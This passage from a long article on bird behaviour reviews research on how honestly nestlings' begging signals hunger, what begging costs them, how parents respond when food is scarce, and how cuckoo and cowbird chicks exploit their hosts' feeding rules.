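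These percentages are low partly because the analysis divided time finely. Judging from the published figures, the starting uncertainty was about 6.6 bits when the researchers ranked the times, equivalent to about a hundred equally likely answers. Five postures can carry at most 2.3 bits, so even a perfect code would have removed only about 35 per cent of that uncertainty. But the starlings' postures carried only 0.16 bits, far below that maximum, and the laboratory example gives a similarly low percentage with only three intervals to tell apart.

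Some measures of how long laboratory chicks held a posture scored far higher, up to 99.6 per cent, but this is probably an artefact. The researchers sorted continuous measures into percentiles, and only 103 displays included a full stretch, so each class contained about one display. With so few displays per class, almost any measure will seem to identify a chick's hunger perfectly. Hunger explained at most 6.4 per cent of the variance in most of these durations.

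The calls added little information about hunger. Only three of eleven call features changed reliably with it. Hungrier chicks called for longer, their lowest notes were higher, and their pitch varied less within a call. The rate of calling, which many earlier studies had linked to hunger, did not change significantly. When the researchers reran the analysis without allowing for differences in how strongly individual chicks respond to hunger, six features seemed to signal it. Some earlier reports of informative calls may therefore be false positives.

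### Honest but imprecise

Begging is imprecise partly because chicks beg for reasons other than their own hunger. In Fresneau, Iserbyt and colleagues' *Size matters but hunger prevails* (2018), blue tit chicks that had gone without food begged for 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds normally. Their siblings, which hadn't missed any food, also begged longer, for 3.5 seconds. A parent that sees a long display can't tell whether the chick is hungry or is responding to a hungry sibling.

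Some of what looks like noise in begging may still be useful to a parent. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido measured time since feeding, which is only one part of need. In their wild broods, smaller chicks stretched higher than larger ones that had gone just as long without food, and a small chick may gain more from a meal. A parent could therefore learn more from begging about need than about the time since the last meal, though the study doesn't show how much more.

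A parent may also not need precise information. Starling parents fed a single chick on 93.5 per cent of visits, so their main task was to choose one gaping mouth out of four or five. Suppose a parent is choosing between a chick that last ate 90 minutes ago and one that last ate 30 minutes ago. It feeds whichever stretches fully, and picks at random if both do or neither does. If the chicks beg independently, the laboratory percentages imply that it will choose the hungrier one about 65 per cent of the time. If the second chick last ate 60 minutes ago, this falls to 56 per cent, but a mistake then matters less. The parent will also be back within minutes, when a chick that missed out will be hungrier and more likely to stretch.

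Parents can also combine weak signals from several chicks. A parent that can't rank its chicks may still notice that four are gaping instead of two and bring more food to the nest as a whole.

### Begging as a bid for attention

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido offer two explanations for such a coarse signal. One is pooling, in which chicks with different levels of hunger give the same display. The other is that some parts of begging evolved mainly to catch the parent's attention and reveal hunger only as a by-product.

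The timing of the display fits the second explanation. Chicks usually went straight to their highest posture and then sank back through the lower ones. If posture were a finely graded signal, a moderately hungry chick would hold a middling posture. A chick that reached full stretch held it for only 2.6 seconds of a display that lasted 13 seconds on average. Much of the time chicks spent in middling postures was therefore the end of a more intense display.

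Parents also decided quickly. They handed over the food an average of 3.8 seconds after entering the nest box, although they stayed for about 16 seconds. They favoured the chick that begged first, no matter how high it stretched, and posture mattered more for chicks that begged later.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict a chick's hunger, giving it the parts of the display in the order a parent would perceive them. Accuracy jumped with the first two parts, the delay before calling and the highest posture, then changed little until the last, the total length of the calling, improved it again. A parent that has already handed over its food can't use the total length for that meal, but might use it to decide how soon to return.

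This evidence fits both explanations. Starting the display at full strength would suit a chick competing for attention, but also a chick using a simple code with two or three levels, because a parent in a hurry needs to read the code at once. The attention explanation does explain why begging is so conspicuous when it carries so little information. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido suggest that attention-seeking may matter less in species that raise one chick at a time, so studying those species would be one way to test the idea.

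Begging only partly steered the parents, who also gave heavier chicks and chicks in favourable positions more food than begging alone would explain. Smaller chicks begged harder, so the parents' preference for heavier ones weakened the effect of begging.

### What begging takes from a chick

Begging took little of house wren nestlings' energy, though it looks strenuous and early theory led biologists to expect it to be. Bachman and Chappell (1998), in *The energetic cost of begging behaviour in nestling house wrens*, measured the chicks' metabolism in a respirometer. Begging raised it 27 per cent above the resting rate, but the chicks begged so briefly that this used only 0.02 per cent of their daily energy at three days old and 0.22 per cent at ten days. Their other movements used 2 and 9 per cent at those ages.

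Energy may be the wrong measure, because a chick can put only a small part of its energy into growth, so even a minor drain might slow it down. In 2001 the British biologist Rebecca Kilner reported that captive canary chicks grew more slowly when she made them beg more. Later experiments on other species gave mixed results. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012), in *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, list the effect sizes. In canaries, magpies and southern shrikes, chicks that begged more fell behind by 0.81 to 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. In house sparrows, ring doves and tree swallows, the difference was between 0.06 and 0.19, which is close to zero.

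Moreno-Rueda and Redondo also asked whether the extra food a chick might win by exaggerating would make up for the harm. They took three southern shrike chicks from each of eight nests and gave each of the three a different treatment for a day. To test the chicks' immune systems, they injected a harmless plant protein into the wing skin, which swells more when the immune response is stronger.

| Treatment | Begging per hour | Food eaten | Weight gained | Swelling |
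|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little begging, normal food | 2 s | 8.9 g | 3.4 g | 1.13 mm |
| More begging, normal food | 30 s | 8.1 g | 3.2 g | 0.73 mm |
| More begging, extra food | 28 s | 10.5 g | 4.8 g | 0.77 mm |

The extra food more than made up for any effect of begging on weight, but the chicks that begged more still had an immune response 32 per cent weaker than that of the chicks that hardly begged. A net loss of this kind could deter exaggeration. However, wild shrike chicks beg for about 100 seconds an hour, so even the chicks that begged more begged far less than normal. The experiment therefore compared almost no begging with a modest amount, and did not test begging beyond what a chick's hunger warrants.

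Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2014), in *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, suspected that one-day experiments were too short. They kept 81 house sparrow chicks for five days and made half of them beg for six minutes an hour, while the others begged for less than ten seconds. Both groups got the same number of larvae. The chicks that begged longer had a weaker immune response within six hours and worse body condition after 48 hours, although two shorter experiments on sparrows had found no effect on growth. They also used more energy over the whole experiment, though the difference was not significant in any single session.

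In most of these experiments, the researchers made some chicks beg more by stimulating them more often, so the harm may have come from the disturbance rather than the begging. Sparrows in the high-begging group, for example, faced a whistle and a dangling larva every ten minutes, while the others faced them every thirty. Repeated disturbance can raise stress hormones, which suppress the immune system.

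Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, designed an experiment to avoid this. They took pairs of spotless starling siblings from 29 nests, carried both chicks to every session and played them the same recordings. One chick got food as soon as it gaped, while the other had to beg for 30 seconds longer. The second chick's displays lasted 34 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for its sibling. The longest display the researchers had timed in wild nests was 33 seconds.

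After two days, the siblings didn't differ significantly on any of 14 measures, which covered weight, stress hormone levels, seven aspects of immunity and five of oxidative stress. This result is contrary to the shrike study, one of the main reports that begging harms immunity, which Redondo also co-wrote. The swelling test showed a slight difference in the direction of harm, but it was well within the range of chance.

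The starling result weakens the case that begging does nestlings serious harm, but it doesn't settle the question. The sparrows' body condition worsened only after 48 hours, about when the starling experiment ended, so the experiment could have missed a slower effect on growth. This can't explain why the starlings showed no immune effect, because that effect appeared in sparrows within hours. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues also suspect that some earlier researchers knew which chicks had begged more when they measured the swelling. That may be true of some studies, but the person who measured the shrikes did not know.

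*Begging efficiency rather than food received causes brood size effect on growth* provides less direct evidence. Zebra finch chicks placed in large broods begged more and grew more slowly than chicks in small broods, although parents fed each chick about equally often. Begging may explain part of the slower growth, but crowded chicks also compete in other ways.

Begging calls can also attract predators, a danger that measuring a chick's health would not detect. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo doubt that this danger keeps individual chicks honest in a large brood, because a predator that finds a nest usually kills every chick in it, including the quiet ones. Once three chicks are calling, a fourth may also add little to the risk.

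If begging does starling chicks no harm, that counts against the traditional reading of Godfray's model, but not against the later theory, which requires only that exaggerating leave a chick worse off. The 2025 experiment didn't test exaggeration. Its chicks begged for an unusually long time, but they had gone without food for about an hour, so they weren't pretending to be hungry.

Begging by full chicks is hard to study because they don't beg of their own accord. Some drugs may make them beg, but these also interfere with the immune response that researchers want to measure. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suggest that hard begging might disturb a full chick's sleep after a meal or reduce blood flow to its gut. A hungry chick has no meal to digest, so it could beg just as hard without that harm.

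## When bird parents ignore begging

Starling parents gave their heavier chicks more food than begging alone would explain, and some other birds favour large chicks much more strongly. A hoopoe mother sometimes forces food into the beak of a large, silent chick while its smaller siblings beg persistently. In the blue-footed booby, a seabird whose chicks may kill one another, the largest chick begs and gets the most food. Tree swallow mothers, however, favour the smaller chicks, which beg more.

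These differences fit poorly with the theory of honest begging, which predicts that the neediest chick will beg hardest and get the most. In *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds*, Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016) proposed that the outcome depends on whether parents can find enough food for the whole brood. They tested the idea on 1,544 results from 306 studies, covering 143 species.

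### Comparing 143 species

The researchers converted each result into a correlation between −1 and 1. A positive score meant that chicks that begged more got more food than their nestmates. They scored parents' responses to body size and to structural signals, such as mouth colour, in the same way. Structural signals take longer to build than a call, so they probably reflect a chick's health more than its current hunger. The researchers left out studies whose measures combined begging with size, such as how high a chick reached.

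They also left out results on how much food parents brought in total. A parent with a score of zero may therefore still work harder when the whole nest is noisy, as long-tailed tits did when researchers played them recorded calls.

The team classed environments by how predictable they were and how good conditions were at the time. They judged predictability from what usually happens to the brood, because where food is unpredictable, parents may lay enough eggs for a good year and lose some of the chicks in other years. They called a species "brood-reducing" if its eggs hatch at least a day apart and the later chicks die more often. If they lacked that information, they used the label only when at least three quarters of broods lose a chick to starvation. They judged current conditions against what was normal for that population. For example, they classed the environment as poor for owls during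 a crash in vole numbers and good for pigeons given extra mealworms and grain.

The table converts the study's averages to ordinary correlations.

| What parents might respond to | Species studied | All species | Brood-reducing species | Species that usually raise the whole brood | Response when food is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | 61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 | stronger |
| Body size | 120 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.19 | weaker |
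| Structural signals | 15 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.33 | weaker |

Parents followed begging more closely in good conditions and relied more on size and structural signals in poor ones. Predictability had a narrower effect than the paper's summary suggests. Parents in brood-reducing species responded to begging about as strongly as other parents, but they favoured large chicks much more. They may also have responded more to structural signals, though with only 15 species that difference could be due to chance. Large chicks had an advantage in almost every species, and parents fed smaller chicks more in only two of the 120.

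The paper's abstract states that parents ignore begging in a quarter of species. These are the 17 of 61 species in which the researchers found no clear link between begging and feeding. Hoopoes do seem to ignore begging at times, but there may be too little data on some of the other species to detect a response. Only 23 per cent of the variation in the begging scores reflected real differences, and the rest was measurement error.

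### Why feeding the neediest can be a mistake

An invented example shows why food supply matters so much. Suppose three chicks, from largest to smallest, need 50, 60 and 100 more meals to survive until they can feed themselves. Parents that can bring 210 meals can raise all three, and they do well to look after the smallest, which would otherwise fall behind. Parents that can bring only 120 meals will raise two chicks if they feed the two larger ones, but only one if they put the smallest first.

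The smallest chick is in the worst condition in both cases, and its begging may be honest. But how much it gains from one more meal depends on whether more meals will follow. Similarly, parents in Godfray's model do best when they give less to the very weakest chicks.

The chicks' signals also differed between the two groups of species. In species where parents usually raise the whole brood, chicks in worse long-term condition begged more (correlation −0.29). In brood-reducing species, begging had no overall relation to long-term condition, but healthier chicks had stronger structural signals (correlation 0.30). Caro and colleagues excluded short-term hunger from this part of the analysis, so parents in brood-reducing species may still learn from begging which chick is hungry. That could be why they still respond to it.

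A comparison like this can't show why begging has less effect when food is short. Parents may give it less weight, or the chicks may all be hungry enough to beg at full strength, so that a parent that wants to feed the neediest can't tell which one that is.

### Do parents choose, or do chicks compete?

Biologists also disagree about how much parents decide which chick gets fed. On one account, parents compare the chicks' signals and choose. On the other, known as scramble competition, the chicks compete by begging and jostling, and the parent feeds the winner. Scramble competition gives the young more power over the parent, but most of that power may go to the strongest chick.

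Royle, Parker and Hartley argued in *Begging for control* (2002) that most of the evidence fits both honest signalling to parents and scramble competition. Biologists had looked for three signs of honest signalling: needier chicks beg harder, chicks that beg harder get more food, and begging is costly. But models of scramble competition also predict all three. They developed such models in *Begging scrambles with unequal chicks* (2002), where chicks differ in both need and competitive ability. They suggested that begging may be honest only when there is little conflict and enough food.

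A study of Tengmalm's owls in the Czech Republic shows how hard the accounts are to separate. Kouba, Bartoš and Šťastný (2014), in *Factors Affecting Vocalization in Tengmalm's Owl (Aegolius funereus) Fledglings*, put radio transmitters on 39 young owls, located them 1,320 times over two summers, and noted whether they were calling. Of the 31 owls they found with prey, 30 were silent. The owls called much more in 2011 than in 2010, when prey was 18.5 times as abundant.

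The researchers concluded that the calls honestly signalled need, but hungry owls competing with one another would also call more. The smaller owls called more in 2010, as the researchers had predicted for honest signals of need, but the larger ones called more in 2011. That reversal resembles the pattern across species, though the team tracked only ten owls in the poor year.

Competition among the young can favour the hungriest rather than the strongest. Barn owl chicks call to one another while their parents are away hunting. According to *Avian hissing sounds*, a 2025 review, the hungriest chick makes more and longer calls, which briefly deters its siblings from begging when a parent arrives. A parent that feeds the most conspicuous chick may then feed the hungriest without having compared them.

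Researchers can separate the two accounts by keeping the chicks the same and changing only the parents' circumstances. If competition among chicks determines who eats, food should be divided similarly in similar broods whichever parents feed them, whereas the division can change if parents choose. Hoopoes already provide some evidence for parental choice, because a chick that sits silently while its mother forces food into its beak hasn't outcompeted its siblings by begging.

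### Similar chicks, different parents

In *Parental control*, Caro, Velasco and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on wild great tits in a Dutch forest. For the first week after hatching, they put about 20 grams of mealworms and wax worms a day, roughly a fifth of what a brood needs, into half of the nest boxes and an empty tray into the others. The extra food helped chicks survive, and 59 per cent of the fed nests lost none that week, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

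On the eighth day the researchers stopped the extra food and gave each pair of parents a foster brood, usually of seven chicks. Each brood included chicks of different sizes, from nests with and without extra food. Going down the size ranking, the researchers fed every other chick by hand until it was full, so that the small chicks weren't all hungry and the large ones weren't all full. They then filmed the parents for several hours. The foster broods given to the two groups of parents didn't differ detectably in weight or in how hard they begged.

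The final analysis covered 1,121 feeding visits at 29 nests. In both groups, chicks that begged harder than their nestmates were more likely to get food. Parents given extra food responded equally to begging from chicks of all sizes. Parents without extra food responded less to begging from the smallest chick, but the researchers found no similar reduction for the other chicks.

The chicks' behaviour doesn't explain the difference. How hard a chick begged depended on whether the researchers had just fed it and on how hard its nestmates were begging. Extra food given to its own parents or its foster parents the week before had no detectable effect. This also rules out the idea that begging mattered less only because every chick was begging at full strength.

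The team had expected parents to switch more dramatically from responding to begging to responding to size. They conclude that the parents, as receivers of the signal, control the outcome. This slightly overstates the evidence, because begging still helped every chick, including the smallest. The team recorded only posture, and only in the middle of the nestling period. They note that older chicks may gain more control by competing physically.

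Great tits don't seem to be the only birds that adjust their response. Caro and colleagues give the example of the hihi, a New Zealand songbird that becomes less sensitive to its chicks' mouth colour when it has extra food. Alpine swifts that breed early, when food is more plentiful, favour nestlings that reflect less ultraviolet light, while those that breed later favour nestlings that reflect more, which is a sign of good condition.

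Begging can lose some of its effect for reasons unrelated to the chick or its honesty. Parents also have private information, because they learn how much food there is while foraging. A chick knows only how much it has eaten, so it can't tell how much weight its parents will give its begging, and signalling more accurately won't necessarily help.

A great tit can also reduce its response to begging more easily than Bergstrom and Bergstrom's ewe, which loses her lamb if she refuses. The bird can adjust within a week, and when food is short it may raise more young by doing so.

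### The dispute over siblings

Parents' circumstances may also affect how honestly chicks evolve to beg. Trivers's theory implies that chicks should exaggerate more when they face more competition, especially from less closely related rivals.

Caro, West and Griffin (2016), in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds*, compared the honesty of begging across 60 species, measuring it by how closely begging followed need. They found that chicks were less honest when they had nestmates, when their parents were likely to breed again, and when their parents were likely to die or "divorce" (change partners between breeding seasons). After a death or a divorce, any later siblings will be half-siblings.

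Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016) lists albatrosses and shearwaters among the most honest species and blackbirds and great tits among the least. Albatrosses and shearwaters both raise one chick at a time and keep the same mate, so these examples can't show how much relatedness matters.

The effect of nestmates is not in dispute, and it also fits the finding of Soler and Avilés (2010), in *Sibling Competition and Conspicuousness of Nestling Gapes in Altricial Birds*, that nestlings are more conspicuous in species where more of the brood dies. Researchers disagree about the effect of divorce. Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, pointed out that both parents usually breed again after a divorce, so the chick gets two sets of half-siblings instead of one set of full siblings.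 Two sets at a relatedness of one quarter add up to one half, the same as one set of full siblings, so they argued that divorce gives a chick no extra reason to exaggerate.

Bebbington and Kingma reanalysed Caro, West and Griffin's data with a new measure of relatedness. The original measure combined death and divorce, with divorce accounting for about half of it on average. Bebbington and Kingma used only the chance that both parents would survive until the next season. They found no link between relatedness and honesty in 63 species, whether they divided the species into two groups or used the exact probabilities.

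They suggested other explanations for the original result. For example, species whose pairs stay together tend to have smaller broods, and their chicks may be more honest because they have fewer nestmates to compete with.

Three of the original researchers and a colleague answered in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* (2019). They argued that a chick's restraint should be credited only with the siblings it adds, not with those that would have hatched anyway. Suppose a chick takes less food, which lets each parent raise one more chick next year. If the parents stay together, the two extra chicks are full siblings, worth 2 × ½ = 1 to the first chick. If the parents divorce, they are half-siblings, worth 2 × ¼ = ½. Divorce may double the number of later broods, but it doesn't double the number of extra siblings that the chick's restraint produces.

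Levin and colleagues also built a simple model with two breeding seasons, in which *d* is the probability that the parents divorce. The share of the parents' resources that a chick does best to take is

8 ÷ [3(4 − *d*)].

The share rises from two thirds if parents never divorce to eight ninths if they always do. In the model, which contains no signals, taking more stands in for begging less honestly.

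Bebbington and Kingma also noted that birds often breed more successfully after a divorce, so there would be more of the later half-siblings. Levin and colleagues calculated that divorce would have to double the parents' success to offset the drop in relatedness. In a sample of 15 species, the average gain was 37 per cent.

Levin and colleagues are right about the arithmetic, but their argument doesn't explain why the link disappeared when Bebbington and Kingma used survival alone. It probably disappeared because survival has two opposite effects on honesty. If both parents usually survive, a chick's later siblings will be full siblings, which should make it more honest, but there will also be more of them to compete with, which should make it less honest.

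The original analysis estimated these effects separately and controlled for brood size. Bebbington and Kingma's test appears to have used survival as its only predictor, so the effects could have cancelled out. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a role for kinship. The evidence in favour isn't strong either, because it comes from comparing species that differ in many other ways. When Levin and colleagues accounted for the benefits of divorce in their 15 species, the link between relatedness and honesty was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048).

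Relatedness within a single nest may be easier to study, because nestmates compete directly for the same meals. Briskie, Naugler and Leech found in *Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness* that chicks beg more intensely when their nestmates are less closely related to them. Intense begging isn't necessarily dishonest, but the finding fits the idea that chicks hold back less when their rivals are more distant kin. The researchers suggested that such begging can evolve when females mate with several males or when another bird lays its eggs in the nest.

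## Cuckoo chicks: when an outsider sends the signal

Nestlings beg harder beside distant relatives, and a common cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest. It is a brood parasite, meaning that its species lays eggs in other species' nests and leaves the hosts to raise the young. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the cuckoo treats reed warblers, small marsh birds that are among its regular hosts in Britain. The female cuckoo comes in the late afternoon, removes one warbler egg and lays her own in its place, within ten seconds. Her egg hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the warblers' eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The warblers feed it in the nest for about 20 days and for another two weeks after it leaves, as it grows to six times their weight.

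A cuckoo chick is unrelated to the warbler that feeds it, so the warbler gains nothing from feeding it. The chick exploits the warbler by drawing effort that the warbler would do better to withhold. However much the chick loses by begging, it can't make itself worth feeding. Its begging works only because warblers respond much as they would to their own young.

### How one chick gets a brood's food

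Reed warblers feed a lone cuckoo chick about as often as an average brood of their own. Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether the cuckoo's size was the reason. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick about as heavy as a cuckoo, and the warblers fed it less often than a cuckoo. When the researchers also played recordings of cuckoo begging calls, the warblers fed these chicks as much as they would a cuckoo. Recorded calls of a warbler brood had the same effect. At ordinary warbler nests, parents brought more food when they heard recordings of a cuckoo or a whole brood, but not of a single warbler chick.

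Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, then worked out the rule that the warblers follow. Parents combine the total area of open gapes they see with the rate of calling they hear. Using both signals, they can judge the brood's needs more accurately than with either alone. A cuckoo has a large gape but only one, so it displays less gape area than a brood does and has to compensate by calling faster.

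The calls are fast enough to do this. One warbler chick gives about 0.3 calls a second, a brood 3.6 and a cuckoo 5.6. The table combines calling rates like these with invented figures for gape area, where one warbler chick's gape counts as 1. It assumes that parents add the two numbers and bring food in proportion to the total.

| In the nest | Gape area (invented) | Calls per second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
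| Four warbler chicks | 4 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| One cuckoo | 2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| One blackbird | 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

With these figures, a cuckoo that called only as fast as a brood would get about a quarter less food. The real rule may not be a simple sum. Kilner and her colleagues fitted one equation linking the chicks' need to their begging and another linking begging to the parents' feeding. In *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar 2017), Kilner says the two equations can't be joined because they use different units. This leaves open whether parents bring exactly as much as chicks demand.

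Kilner and her colleagues concluded that the cuckoo chick exploits the way its hosts already respond to begging, rather than mimicking a brood as Davies had proposed, because a single gape with very rapid calls isn't a copy of any warbler brood. Later work supports this. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared four host species with the cuckoos raised in their nests, and found that note structure differed between the hosts but not between the cuckoos. Cuckoo calls can even raise feeding by red-winged blackbirds, which live in North America and don't normally meet common cuckoos. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, a 2025 study, found that cuckoo calls made barn swallows feed nestlings less.

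An older explanation is that hosts can't resist a cuckoo chick because it looks like an exceptionally good chick. Bateson (2017), in *Communication between Parents and Offspring*, still calls it a "super-offspring". The cuckoo's bright red mouth seemed the most likely attraction, but the evidence is against this. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of host nestlings and found that robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave them no extra food.

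Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, found that a cuckoo chick's begging varied with its hunger. The begging is honest in that respect, and a warbler can use it to tell when the chick needs food. But the warbler is wrong about whose chick it is feeding, and its rule for judging the needs of a brood of several chicks gives the wrong answer for a single cuckoo.

The cuckoo also takes less than one might expect, given that it isn't related to the warblers and so has no genetic interest in their later young. Kilner and Davies found that a single cuckoo grew only about as fast as four warbler chicks together, and more slowly than a blackbird chick. Relative to need, cuckoos got more food than warbler broods by one measure but not by another. Davies suggests that greater demands might fail in the long run. Warblers work harder for a while if researchers enlarge their brood,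 but a cuckoo depends on them for five weeks and would suffer if they couldn't keep up.

A warbler chick that called as rapidly as a cuckoo would make all the extra calls itself but share the extra food with its siblings. This may be why warbler chicks don't call that way. A cuckoo chick doesn't have to share, because it has already removed its nestmates.

### Wing patches and borrowed nestmates

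The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, also clears the nest and then has only one mouth to show. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, found that it makes up for this with a visual signal rather than sound. It has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing, close in colour to the inside of its mouth, which it displays when a foster parent arrives with food. When the two researchers painted the patches black, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*.

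The patches don't look much like mouths to a person, but the nest is fairly dark. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005), in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, argue that the hosts mistake them for gapes. Chicks also display the patches more often the longer they have gone without food, so here again the signal exaggerates the number of chicks but still reflects hunger.

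Brown-headed cowbirds, North American brood parasites, often grow up beside the host's own chicks. This puzzled biologists, because a cowbird is unrelated to these chicks and has to compete with them for food. In 2004, Kilner, Madden and Hauber showed in *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources* that the nestmates can attract more food than they eat.

The researchers worked in New York State with Eastern phoebes, a flycatcher that cowbirds often use as a host. According to Innovations Report's *Parasitic cowbirds thrive with a less ruthless strategy than cuckoos*, they put one cowbird egg into each of 20 phoebe nests. Ten of the cowbirds grew up alone, and the other ten grew up with two phoebe chicks each. The researchers filmed the feeding and weighed the chicks daily. By the eighth day, the cowbirds raised with phoebe chicks were on average 14 per cent heavier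 than those raised alone.

Press accounts differ on how often the phoebes brought food. Innovations Report gives about 4 feeds an hour for three chicks and 1.5 for a lone cowbird, while the Associated Press (2004) gives 36 and 14, which is nearly the same ratio. The cowbird took 56 per cent of the food in a shared nest, so by the Associated Press figures it got about 20 feeds an hour there, compared with 14 alone. An equal third would have given it only 12. It had to take at least 39 per cent of the food to gain from its nestmates' begging.

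The advantage therefore depends on the cowbird outcompeting the host's young. Across 18 host species, Hauber and his colleagues found that cowbirds grew best with about two nestmates. A common cuckoo probably couldn't do the same. Kilner told Sridhar that the cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that it would starve if it shared their food.

For the phoebes, the result of the second test of steering is mixed. Three begging chicks need more food than one, and the phoebe chicks in the experiment ate about as much as they would have without a cowbird. But over half the parents' work went to an unrelated chick.

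### Why hosts reject the egg but feed the chick

Many hosts defend themselves well at the egg stage. Experiments with model eggs show that birds learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that differ. In response, cuckoos have evolved eggs that resemble those of most of their regular hosts. A cuckoo chick looks nothing like a warbler chick, yet Davies reports that even hosts that throw out odd eggs never reject the chick.

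Hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence against the chick. In 1993, the Israeli zoologist Arnon Lotem offered another explanation, that learning to recognise chicks would harm these hosts more than it helped them.

Suppose a warbler learns to recognise both its eggs and its chicks from whatever is in its first nest. If a cuckoo lays in that nest, the clutch still contains warbler eggs, so the bird learns to accept both kinds and is no worse off than one that never learned. But the brood contains only the cuckoo, so the bird would take cuckoos for its own young and reject its real young in every later year.

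An invented example shows how large the difference is. Cuckoos lay in one nest in five, and a nest without a cuckoo produces four young. Rejecting a cuckoo egg saves 2.5 young on average. Abandoning a cuckoo chick comes too late to save the brood, but the pair can nest again and raise two young. The birds make no other mistakes. The table gives the average number of young from each nest after the first.

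| Rule | If the first nest had no cuckoo | If the first nest had a cuckoo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all eggs and chicks | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Reject unfamiliar eggs | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Reject unfamiliar chicks | 3.6 | 0 | 2.9 |

Learning the eggs helps and learning the chicks does harm. Changing how common cuckoos are doesn't reverse the second result. Let *p* be the share of nests with a cuckoo, *V* the number of young from an undisturbed nest, and *R* the number from a replacement nest. A bird that accepts every chick averages (1 − *p*)*V* from each later nest. A bird that learns its chicks averages

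(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*)*V* + *pR*],

because it raises any young at all only if it learned from the right brood. The second figure is larger only if *R* exceeds *V*, whatever the value of *p*. More cuckoos would give the bird more chances to use what it had learned, but would also make it more likely to learn the wrong thing. A replacement nest, started later in the season, will rarely be worth more than an undisturbed one.

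Lotem's argument applies to parasites that remove the host's young. Where both kinds of chick grow up together, a host can learn to recognise both, so being parasitised in its first breeding year does less harm. Davies notes that parasitic chicks tend to resemble host chicks more in such species. *Vidua* finches, for instance, match the mouth patterns of the African finches they grow up with, which suggests that those hosts do discriminate between chicks.

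But Lawes and Marthews (2003), in *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts*, point out that hosts in this position generally don't reject parasitic chicks either, although they could save much of their brood by doing so. The difficulty of learning from a brood with only a cuckoo in it can't explain those cases.

Grim (2006), in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, concluded that no earlier explanation of why hosts accept parasitic chicks applied to all hosts. Most birds have the abilities needed to tell a foreign chick from their own. Grim argued that hosts seldom use these abilities against parasites because parasitic chicks are rare, in part since hosts reject many of the eggs before they hatch. He therefore expected chick rejection mainly in hosts that can't reject the eggs.

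This complements Lotem's argument, which rules out only recognition learned from a bird's first brood. A bird could avoid the trap by using a standard it didn't learn that way.

### The call that fairy-wrens teach their embryos

Superb fairy-wrens, small Australian songbirds, seem to have such a standard. They also fit Grim's prediction, because their domed nests are dark inside and experiments had found no sign that Australian hosts reject odd eggs. Kilner and Naomi Langmore found that fairy-wrens sometimes desert a bronze-cuckoo chick and start again elsewhere. According to National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, about 40 per cent of fairy-wrens with a cuckoo chick desert it.

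Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens*, describe a possible basis for these decisions. The researchers found it by accident when microphones they had put under nests to record alarm calls picked up females calling to their eggs. *Fairy Wren Passwords* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a description of the call as a two-second trill of 19 elements, which the mother gives about once every four minutes in the last days of incubation. After hatching, her chicks beg with a call that includes one note from the trill, and this note varies a lot between broods.

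The researchers swapped eggs between nests to find out whether chicks inherit the note or learn it. The chicks' calls resembled their foster mother's more than their genetic mother's, so at least part of the resemblance comes from learning in the egg. In playback experiments, adults responded more to the begging of chicks from their own nest than to begging by other fairy-wrens or cuckoos.

A mother who teaches the call avoids Lotem's trap because she judges chicks by her own note. Even if her first brood is a single cuckoo, she still expects that note the following year. A cuckoo embryo can hear the call too, but it hatches sooner. *Forging a New Link* explains that fairy-wren embryos have about five days to learn the call and cuckoos only two, which may be too few.

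The evidence that parents detect cuckoos by the missing note is less direct. Few cuckoos laid in the nests the team studied, so the researchers had little chance to see parents desert a chick that lacked the note. Scientific American reported that biologists already knew fairy-wrens discriminate against foreign begging calls, so parents may be reacting to broader differences between wren and cuckoo calls.

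A later study of red-backed fairy-wrens suggests another use for the call. Colombelli-Négrel and her colleagues recorded 67 nests over four breeding seasons in Queensland and played begging calls to the parents, who fed more when the calls resembled the mother's. The researchers suggested to BirdGuides that a good match may also show parents which chicks are most vigorous. The call could therefore have evolved partly as a signal between parents and their own young, with protection against cuckoos as an added benefit.

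Cuckoos can also learn after hatching. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos sound like fairy-wrens, their usual hosts. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes an experiment in which researchers moved some of them to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills. Over the nestling period, the chicks changed the pitch range and length of their calls until they closely matched the thornbills'. A mother's note protects her only if she tests for it before a cuckoo chick has had time to find out which calls get it fed.

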